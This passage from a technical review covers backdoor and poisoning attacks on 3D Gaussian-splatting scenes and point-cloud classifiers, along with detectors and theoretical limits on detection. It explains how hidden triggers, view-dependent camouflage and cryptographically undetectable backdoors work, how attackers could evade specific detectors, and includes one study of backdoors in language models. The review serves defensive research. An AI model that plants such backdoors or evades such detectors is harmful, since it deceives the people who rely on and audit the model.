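*GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who fits the scene and publishes the result. The attack alternates between three kinds of training. The first fits only the false picture at the trigger viewpoint. The large errors there cause the software to split and clone Gaussians, as it would for missing detail, producing many tiny Gaussians that together reproduce the false picture from that angle. The second trains on nearby viewpoints using renderings from a clean model, so that the false content doesn't spill into them. The third uses the original photographs to restore the rest of the scene.

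On Mip-NeRF 360, the false view reached 37.7 dB and ordinary test views reached 26.0 dB. In the same comparison, StealthAttack reached 30.6 dB on the false view and 25.7 dB on ordinary test views.

The tiny Gaussians are difficult to filter out. When Hong and colleagues deleted the 40% of Gaussians that contributed least to the scene or were least visible, the false view still reached about 30.5 dB. Deleting the densest 5% of clusters left it at 35.9 dB. Further training on clean photographs didn't remove it either. The model's total size doesn't reveal the attack. A poisoned model had 727,000 Gaussians and its clean counterpart had 973,000, because the restoration stage removed more Gaussians elsewhere than the attack added.

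The false view fades gradually as the camera moves away from the trigger viewpoint. The similarity between the poisoned model's renderings and a clean model's rose from 17.8 dB at 1° from the trigger to 22.4 dB at 4°. A defender could therefore render the scene from a grid of viewpoints and look for views that differ sharply from their neighbours. For cameras on a hemisphere around a single object, a grid with 5° spacing would need about 825 renderings, which takes seconds on a fast graphics card, and would place a viewpoint within about 3.5° of the trigger.

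In a street or a room, the camera can move and turn in any direction, so there are many possible viewpoints. Reflections and objects coming into view from behind a wall also cause sharp changes in clean scenes. Hong and colleagues don't report searching across viewpoints for such changes, and it's unclear how often a search would raise false alarms.

The second way to get around multi-view consistency is to use colour that changes with viewing direction. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finished scene and no photographs. It renders the scene from chosen angles, changes the renderings with an image generator, and trains the scene further so that the changes appear only from those angles. A car can look normal from the ground while its roof looks like road surface from above, which hides it from an overhead object detector.

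Each Gaussian's colour in this setting depends on nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue. These can describe only smooth changes with viewing direction, so a false colour tends to spread into nearby angles. The attack counters this by also training on unaltered renderings, especially near the edges of the chosen region. Hull and colleagues report that the attack kept 97.5% of its effectiveness against DEGauss and 93.9% against DefenseSplat, two recent defences. They had to rebuild both defences because neither had public code. A user could delete the direction-dependent coefficients from a downloaded scene, which should weaken the attack but would also remove real reflections.

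### What a consistency check can find

A defender might try to check a finished scene by rendering it from many angles and testing whether the renderings agree. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GhostSplat*, prove that one version of this idea can't work. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all collections of views that some Gaussian scene could produce. A defence that only restores consistency replaces a suspect collection $R$ with the closest member of $\mathcal{M}$:

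$$D(R)=\arg\min_{R'\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert R'-R\rVert .$$

If $R$ comes from a Gaussian scene, it already belongs to $\mathcal{M}$. The closest member is then $R$ itself, so the defence leaves $R$ unchanged.

The proof concerns networks that turn a few photographs into a Gaussian scene in one pass, but the argument also applies to scenes from StealthAttack, GaussTrap and ComplicitSplat. A car visible from only one spot is still a valid arrangement of Gaussians. A consistency check can expose conflicts between photographs, but a finished scene is always consistent with itself in this sense. So the defender needs further information, such as the original photographs, a trusted copy of the scene, or an expectation that a car doesn't vanish when the camera moves.

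Even that expectation fails against GhostSplat. Its trigger is a faint pattern in the input photographs that makes the poisoned network place a false object at a fixed point in space, where it appears correctly from every viewpoint. In its strongest settings, the attack inserted objects 96% of the time and deleted them 100% of the time on scenes the network hadn't seen, and it never activated on clean inputs. The false object did have to be consistent across viewpoints during training, because the network failed to learn it when it stayed at the same position in the image instead of the same position in space. Poisoning 5% to 10% of the training examples was too little for the attack to work, but 25% was enough.

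### The Poison-3DGS benchmark

These attack papers mostly measure how good the false view looks. Poison-3DGS, the benchmark that Bui-Huynh and colleagues published in June 2026, asks instead how well a defender can tell poisoned scenes from clean ones. Its 37 clean scenes come from three standard collections and include indoor, outdoor and hand-held captures. Each of the 414 poisoned variants has a clean counterpart. The variants cover four families:

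- StealthAttack, in 120 variants with 30 different false objects and varying object sizes and target views.
- Poison-splat, with different limits on pixel changes and different shares of altered photographs.
- 3D-GSW, a watermarking method that hides a message in the colour, opacity, rotation and scale of a finished scene's Gaussians.
- GuardSplat, which hides a message only in the direction-dependent colour coefficients.

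None of the detectors trains on examples of the attacks. They work at four stages, the first of which is examining the photographs. The patch comparison in SoftPatch+ is well suited to detecting StealthAttack, because the attack's false object appears in only a few photographs and the rest show what the scene should look like.

The second stage examines the geometry recovered by structure from motion. One detector uses a pretrained network called Sonata to give every sparse point a feature vector, then applies an isolation forest. The forest repeatedly splits the points at random and treats a point as unusual if it ends up alone after only a few splits. A false point in empty space should be easy to isolate. Four other detectors at this stage directly test whether the photographs are consistent with one another.

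The third stage monitors the fitting process by recording the gradient of the fitting error with respect to each Gaussian's position and grouping these gradients by photograph. One detector scores the scene by the size of the gradients, a few of which are usually much larger than the rest. Another looks for a dominant direction in the gradients, as spectral signature methods do for classifiers.

The fourth stage has only the finished Gaussians. Gaussian-MAE is a network that learned to fill in missing attributes of Gaussians, and the detector uses it to turn the whole scene into a vector $\hat z$ of length 1. It does the same for the clean scenes, averages their vectors, and rescales the average to a vector $\hat\mu$ of length 1. The suspicion score is

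$$s=-\hat z\cdot\hat\mu,$$

so a scene scores higher the less it resembles the typical clean scene.

The table gives the best AUROC for each attack and stage. The number in brackets is how many of the 37 clean scenes that detector flags when it catches 95% of the poisoned ones. The two watermarks change only the finished Gaussians, so they can't be detected at earlier stages.

| Attack | Photographs | Estimated geometry | Training behaviour | Final Gaussians |
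|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthAttack | 0.768 (23) | 0.766 (33) | 0.780 (29) | 0.681 (35) |
| Poison-splat | 0.496 (33) | 0.594 (33) | 0.598 (34) | 0.806 (18) |
| 3D-GSW | – | – | – | 0.689 (34) |
| GuardSplat | – | – | – | 0.488 (36) |

Poison-splat is the clearest example of an attack that is easier to detect at a later stage than the one the attacker tampers with. The attacker changes the photographs, but the extra Gaussians are visible in the finished model.

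The four tests of consistency between photographs scored only 0.480 to 0.578 on StealthAttack. They barely help to find a false object, even though the assumption that photographs of a scene should agree seemed to make such an object sure to fail. Perhaps one altered region is too small to stand out, because reflections, moving leaves and badly matched walls also make clean photographs disagree.

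### How much the scores can support

None of these detectors is ready to screen scenes in practice. Across all detectors and attacks, FPR@95TPR ranges from 0.486 to 1.0. Even in the best result, on Poison-splat, Gaussian-MAE flags 18 of the 37 clean scenes when set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. If one scene in a hundred were poisoned, only about 2% of the scenes it flagged would actually be poisoned.

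The benchmark is also too small to rank detectors with similar scores. Bui-Huynh and colleagues describe training behaviour as the most separable stage for StealthAttack, but the AUROC for training behaviour is only slightly higher than for the photographs (0.780 compared with 0.768). A detector must order 4,440 clean-poisoned pairs (37 clean scenes × 120 poisoned variants), so this 0.012 gap is about 53 pairs. Each clean scene appears in 120 pairs, so the result could have reversed if one clean scene had moved past half of the poisoned variants in either ranking.

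For a test of this size, an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation. The true standard error is probably larger, because the 120 variants come from the same 37 scenes and aren't independent. The gap between the two scores is less than a third of the standard error of either. SoftPatch+ has the lower AUROC but also fewer false positives, flagging 23 clean scenes where the gradient detector flags 29. The evidence doesn't show that either stage is better.

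The result for Poison-splat is much more reliable. The final Gaussians score 0.806 and the next-best stage scores 0.598, a gap too large for one or two scenes to explain. However, choosing the best of several detectors after seeing the results inflates every score in the table, and a defender would have to choose a detector in advance.

GuardSplat's scores are slightly below chance for all three detectors of finished scenes (0.426 to 0.488), which may be due to the scoring rule. The benchmark leaves a clean scene out of the average when scoring that scene, but includes it when scoring its poisoned variant. If the watermark hardly changes the vector $\hat z$, the poisoned variant will be slightly closer to an average that includes its clean counterpart, so it will look slightly more normal than the clean scene.

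### Watermarks and informed attackers

Two of the four families are methods for protecting ownership. They count as poisoning only because the benchmark's broad definition covers any unauthorised change. This definition has some merit, because an attacker who downloads a scene has the same access as someone adding a watermark, and ComplicitSplat exploits the same colour coefficients that GuardSplat changes. A detector that could find hidden messages in those coefficients might also find camouflage.

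The Gaussians don't record whether a change was authorised. An artist who watermarks their own work makes the same change as a stranger who marks it without permission. A detector that worked perfectly on GuardSplat would flag both, so a site that hosts watermarked scenes would get an alarm for every one. The watermarks are also designed to leave the visible scene unchanged, whereas a harmful edit has to show something different from at least one angle. The score of 0.488 is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector would find a false object.

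A cryptographic hash is a more direct way to detect changes made after publication. If the owner publishes a hash of the original file, anyone can check whether their copy matches it. This catches every later change, including a watermark, but not an attack made before the owner computed the hash.

The benchmark's other weakness is that it includes no attacker who knows about the detectors. This matters a great deal for StealthAttack, because Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute the trace it leaves in training behaviour to the noise it adds to the other photographs. In tests by Ke and colleagues, the attack still succeeded without the noise in six of seven scenes. Leaving out the noise would also improve the other views by 1.6 dB, so an attacker might lose very little by evading this detector.

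The noise also makes it unclear who could use this detector. An attacker who adds noise during fitting controls the process and is unlikely to provide honest records of it. A defender who runs the fitting could see the gradients, but the attacker would then have to tamper with the defender's software to add the noise.

The number of Gaussians in the finished model might be a simpler clue. Ke and colleagues found that their full attack reduced this number by 88% on Mip-NeRF 360, which they attribute to the noise. That reduction would take the garden scene from 5.7 million Gaussians to about 0.7 million, fewer than the much simpler bonsai scene needs. The benchmark includes no detector that only counts Gaussians. Such a detector would have to flag both high and low counts, since Poison-splat increases the number of Gaussians, and it would probably fail if the attacker left out the noise.

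### Marking edited Gaussians

*GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of a finished scene that someone has changed with editing software, which a scene-level score can't identify. It gives every Gaussian an extra number that measures how likely that Gaussian is to have been tampered with.

The method first renders the scene from many viewpoints and runs SAFIRE, an image-forgery detector, on each rendering to mark regions that appear false. It then projects the centre of each Gaussian into every rendering. The Gaussian gets a vote of 1 if its centre falls in a marked region, 0 if it falls elsewhere in the image, and no vote if it falls outside the image. Gaussians whose votes are mostly 1 start with a high tampering value. Voting corrects errors that SAFIRE makes from only a few angles.

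Next, the method compares attributes. It treats Gaussians with high values as tampered and those with very low values as authentic, and computes the average attributes of each group, $F^h$ and $F^l$. The attributes are position, opacity, size, rotation and colour. For an uncertain Gaussian with attributes $F_i$, the value moves in the direction

$$u_i=\mathrm{sign}\big(\lVert F_i-F^l\rVert^2-\lVert F_i-F^h\rVert^2\big).$$

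If opacity were the only attribute and averaged 0.9 in the tampered group and 0.4 in the authentic one, a Gaussian with opacity 0.7 would be at squared distances of 0.04 and 0.09 from those averages. Its tampering value would rise because it is closer to the tampered group. The method also renders the tampering values as images, compares the images with the regions SAFIRE marked, and adjusts the values over many rounds.

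Han and colleagues tested this on 11 edited scenes and measured how well the marked areas matched areas outlined by hand. They used F1, which is 1 for a perfect match, and intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between two areas divided by their combined area. The last column shows the best F1 among three simpler methods that also start from SAFIRE.

| Type of edit | F1 | IoU | Best alternative, F1 |
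|---|---|---|---|
| Added object | 0.951 | 0.908 | 0.467 |
| Changed object | 0.902 | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| Removed object | 0.781 | 0.643 | 0.487 |

Removals are probably hardest because the tampered object is gone, leaving only the Gaussians that the editing software used to fill the gap. For changed objects, F1 stayed between 0.857 and 0.896 when the researchers blurred the images, added noise to the images, or added noise to the Gaussians' size or opacity.

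The attribute comparison, the part of the method specific to 3D, contributes very little. Removing it lowered the average F1 only from 0.884 to 0.879, which means little with 11 scenes. Removing the repeated adjustment lowered F1 to 0.849. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from combining SAFIRE's results across viewpoints. The published formula also doesn't rescale the attributes. Position can vary over a much larger range than opacity, so the comparison may mostly measure whether a Gaussian is near the tampered region.

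Han and colleagues report one test of GS-Checker on an authentic scene, a tree stump. SAFIRE wrongly marked parts of the scene as edited, and GS-Checker removed those marks. One authentic scene can't establish a false positive rate, so GS-Checker is better suited to locating an edit that someone already suspects than to screening downloaded scenes.

Edited scenes also tend to provide more evidence for the vote than poisoned ones. Editing software usually changes an object so that it looks right from every side, so most viewpoints can provide evidence, while the attacker in StealthAttack wants the false object to be visible from only a few. If a false car is visible in one rendering out of 100 and SAFIRE marks it there, its Gaussians may get one vote for tampering and as many as 99 against. The projection ignores what blocks the view, so even a rendering in which a wall hides the car would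 count as a vote that its Gaussians are authentic. GS-Checker would then label the false car authentic for the same reason that it labeled the tree stump authentic.

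## Whether a hidden trigger can always be told from a natural feature

Nearly every detector described so far relies on an assumption about what tampering looks like, and attackers have found ways to violate most of these assumptions. Theorists have therefore asked whether a detector could work without assuming anything about the attack.

### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a hidden trigger cannot always be told from a natural feature. The argument starts with robust statistics, the field behind detectors such as spectral signatures. Methods in that field assume that an adversary supplies a small share of the data and that the rest comes from a distribution whose general shape is known. An outlier is a point that this distribution would rarely produce. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs,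 so there is no agreed standard for what counts as an outlier among them. The same seems true of 3D scans.

The second premise is that a trigger can be a plausible feature. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

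The third premise is that some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". The antlers are the better example, since "tennis ball" is arguably a correct label. The intrinsic backdoors in point-cloud classifiers and the birthday cakes in CC3M are similar cases.

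If a planted feature can look exactly like a natural one, a detector built without assumptions has no basis for flagging only the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption, stated or not. One defence they examine relies on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can violate that assumption. Some certified defences rely on common features being enough for good accuracy, although models also need features that appear in only a few examples.

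The argument rules out a universal detector, but it doesn't show that typical attacks are hard to find. Most of the attacks tested on point clouds use poisoned examples with false labels, and clean data rarely contains hundreds of chairs labelled "table" with the same cluster of points beside them.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature when $k$ training examples have it. The output is the margin by which the model prefers the example's given label. The feature's strength is

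$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A chair in the training data might have a trigger and the false label "table". Without similar examples in training, the model might score "table" 3 below "chair", a margin of −3. With 15 such examples, it might score "table" 5 above "chair", so the margin rises by 8, or about 0.53 per example. Any effective backdoor must produce a rise like this, so the assumption follows partly from the attack's success. It also requires that no natural feature with equally many examples be as strong.

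To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output on that image based on which other images were in the training set. The formula's weights show how much each training image improves or worsens that output. Training on some poisoned images should improve the model's output on other poisoned images, so the detector searches for the group with the strongest mutual effect. An exact search is too slow, so the detector swaps images in and out of many random groups and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final group.

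The scores had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.96 on eight attacks with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. Removing the highest-scoring images, usually 10% of the data, and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or less for three of the four dirty-label attacks.

The assumption initially failed for one dirty-label attack at a 5% poison rate. Half the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. However, the researchers diagnosed the failure using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't have.

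### Every chair of one make

A training set might contain 1,000 chairs, of which 15 are the same make and have the same small knob under the seat. No other object has this knob. A network may learn to associate the knob with "chair", and someone could then make it mislabel a table by attaching the knob.

If the real chairs instead had no knob and a dishonest contributor added it to the 15 scans, only the knob's origin would differ. The labels would still be correct and every point would be in the same place, so the two training sets would be identical. A detector given only the data, or only a network trained on it, couldn't tell the two cases apart.

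The strongest-feature method might not flag the knob in either case. The network can recognise these chairs by their legs and seats, so more examples with the knob may not help much. The backdoor would probably be weak for the same reason. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests at a 5% poison rate, models classified 72% of triggered images correctly when the poisoned images had true labels and no added distortion. With false labels, they classified 11% to 13% correctly.

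The result could change if the 15 chairs also had an unusual shape, like beanbags. The network might then need several examples to recognise the others, so the make would be a strong feature even if nobody had tampered with the scans. Khaddaj and colleagues give rare dog breeds as an example of a natural feature that a model learns quickly from a few pictures. Their method could therefore flag clean scans.

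Strength measures how much examples with a feature help the model label similar examples. It doesn't measure the effect of moving the feature to another object, but a defender can test this on point clouds by copying the knob onto some tables. If the network then labels the tables as chairs, it has a weakness that someone could exploit, whether the knob was planted or natural. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to look for the planted one first.

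This is reasonable for a trainer who only wants a safe classifier, but not for one who wants to accuse a supplier. An accusation needs outside information, such as a fresh scan of the same make. Even partial information, such as which contributor supplied which scans, could show that the knob appears only in one contributor's files.

### A backdoor hidden by the trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who trains the model. For example, a bank might hire a company to build a classifier for loan applications. The classifier works normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly altering the application. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster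 than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

They prove this for two kinds of backdoor:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU units |
| What the defender may inspect | Only answers to queries | All weights, the training data and the random numbers |
| What the trainer changes | The finished classifier | The random numbers used in training |
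| Hardness assumption | Functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Lattice problems are hard (cosine), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU) |

The signature backdoor adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. The construction doesn't hide this check, so anyone with the weights could look for it. But without the secret key, they couldn't efficiently find an input that activates it. The theorem covers PointNet, although randomly dropping points would probably destroy a simple signature stored in the coordinates.

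The cosine version hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the weights. Its classifier is

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer chooses vectors that look normally distributed but whose inner product with the secret key is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a period. For example, $\cos(2\pi\times0.1)=0.81$ becomes $\cos(2\pi\times0.6)=-0.81$. Every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to find a faint periodic pattern along an unknown direction, a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE).

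Practical networks usually train all their layers, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Anyone with one triggered input for the cosine classifier and its original can subtract them to get the key. A customer can prevent this backdoor by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Under certain conditions on the data, a customer who knows the maximum trigger size can also neutralise the backdoor, without detecting it, by averaging predictions over noisy copies of each input.

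### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding very short steps between its points is hard, and cryptographers use this difficulty to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods when the problems are extremely large.

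The algorithm doesn't apply to the lattices behind the cosine theorem. It exploits the extra algebraic structure that some encryption systems use for efficiency, as Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). The hardness of CLWE depends on arbitrary lattices without this structure. *Continuous LWE* (2020) showed that an efficient method for solving CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of standard lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a version of this argument that needs no quantum computer.

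According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other findings in the same release strengthen the theory behind them. The assumption behind the cosine theorem therefore still stands, with slightly more support than before. A future quantum algorithm for unstructured lattices could undermine this assumption, but an auditor would need a large quantum computer to run the algorithm.

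The ReLU version depends on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time method is known when the hidden group is small enough.

### An attacker who can only add data

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems don't cover the dishonest contributor in the chair-and-table example. The cosine backdoor requires control of the random numbers, and the signature backdoor requires control of the finished classifier. A contributor controls neither, and the trainer can examine the altered scans. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, citing the success of spectral defences. They don't prove this, and those defences have known failures.

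*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more precise reason for the difference. In a dirty-label attack, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many examples, each correctly marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model by poisoning the data either.

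Kaneko tested this on four language models, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

The theorem concerns recovering a rule from known examples and doesn't address how to discover a backdoor. The company in the chair example has no such known examples, because it can't tell which of its scans are poisoned. The theorem also requires the triggered inputs in training to resemble those used later, so it doesn't cover the attacks by Qi, Xie and colleagues, which use weaker triggers in training than in the final attack.

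### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what a defender could achieve with unlimited computing power. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$ and poisoned ones from $P_b$. A fair coin decides whether the $N$ training examples all come from $P_0$ or from the mixture

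$$P_1=(1-\gamma)P_0+\gamma P_b,$$

where $\gamma$ is the expected poison rate. The detector has to say which happened. Its error rate must be at most $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of distributions, so it can't rely on the attacker making a convenient choice.

The researchers prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee an error rate below one half. This holds even if the defender has the training data and knows $P_0$ exactly, and even if $P_0$ and $P_b$ overlap only slightly. When the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is finite, the training set must satisfy

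$$N^2+LN\ \ge\ L\,(\beta|\mathcal X|-1),$$

where $L=\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$ grows as the permitted error rate shrinks, and $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between the two distributions.

For example, clean examples might be random numbers from one to a million, while the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret tenth of those numbers. Each poisoned number looks ordinary, so the only clue is that numbers repeat more often than they would in clean data. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a minimum of 400 examples. Point clouds have far more possible values, so with 1,024 points and each coordinate rounded to 256 levels, the minimum exceeds $10^{2300}$ training clouds.

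Detection is much easier when the defender knows the attacker's distribution. If every example is poisoned and the defender knows which tenth the attacker uses, checking a single number gives the right answer 95% of the time. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector has to rely on some knowledge of the attacker, whether or not its designers make it explicit.

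Their definition also doesn't require the backdoor to work. An attacker who picks a secret tenth at random leaves no pattern to detect, but there may be nothing for a network to learn either. A useful trigger has to be regular enough for the network to learn, which rules out many of the distributions in the theorem. The theorem doesn't show how much easier detection becomes with this restriction.

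### Finding poison and training safely

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, assume the trainer knows which changes the attacker might make, but not which one the attacker has chosen. In their account, a backdoor is possible when a model can assign arbitrary labels to unnatural inputs while still classifying natural ones correctly. They call the extent of this ability "memorization capacity".

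Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers. Tables lie at $(-1,0)$ and chairs at $(1,0)$, so the second number is always zero. The attacker adds a trigger to some chairs, which moves them to $(1,1)$, and labels them "table". A slanted line can still separate all the examples by label, so ordinary training succeeds and the classifier learns the backdoor.

A trainer who knows that the trigger moves an example by at most 1 can require the line to stay at least 1 away from every example. A line that separates the labels this way exists for the clean data but not for the poisoned data, because $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have different labels and are only 1 apart. A trainer who finds no such line can therefore tell that the data is poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, given enough clean and poisoned examples. The proof assumes that all the clean labels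 are correct, since an annotator's mistake could also leave no such line.

They also show that, under similar assumptions, finding poisoned examples and training a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems. A trainer who can find the poison can delete it and train safely. Conversely, a trainer with a method that resists backdoors could use it to find the poison, because the resulting classifier would label a triggered chair "chair" and so disagree with its false label, "table". This result concerns mislabelled poison, so it doesn't apply to the correctly labelled chairs with the knob.

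### What a fair adaptive test must contain

Every detector depends on an assumption, so a fair test should include an attacker who knows that assumption and tries to violate it. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues' defence averages over noisy copies, which can neutralise a small trigger, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. The attacker should also optimise against the detector's actual score. The adaptive attacker in the RemedyGS test used an indirect goal instead, which barely changed the attack.

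The test must also measure how much attack success the attacker gives up to avoid detection. Suppose a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs from an ordinary attack that works 98% of the time. If evasion lowers detection to 40% and attack success to 60%, the attack succeeds less often but is more dangerous, because the share of attempts that both escape detection and succeed rises from about 5% to 36%, if the two are independent. Kaneko's measure of the attacker's accuracy also counts clean inputs that produce the attacker's output as errors. A model that always gives this output has a perfect attack success rate but scores only 50% on Kaneko's measure.

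Low poison rates matter because an attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. Manoj and Blum prove this for some models with many unused features, where the poisoned share can approach zero as the clean dataset grows. Khaddaj and colleagues tested no poison rates below 1.5%, which is well above the rate PCBA needed on point clouds.

A fair test also needs several triggers, with a separate result for each. Pichler and colleagues require a low error rate for every allowed attack, not just on average. A detector that catches 99% of inputs with each of four triggers but only 10% with a fifth averages about 81%, and an attacker who knew this would use the fifth.

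Finally, researchers should fix the threshold and all other settings before they see the attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the subset size for their difficult 5% attack and removed 20% of the images instead of 10% because they knew the dataset contained more poison. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defence studies test only backdoored models and don't report false alarms on clean ones. A fair test should include clean models and datasets, some with natural features like the chair's knob.
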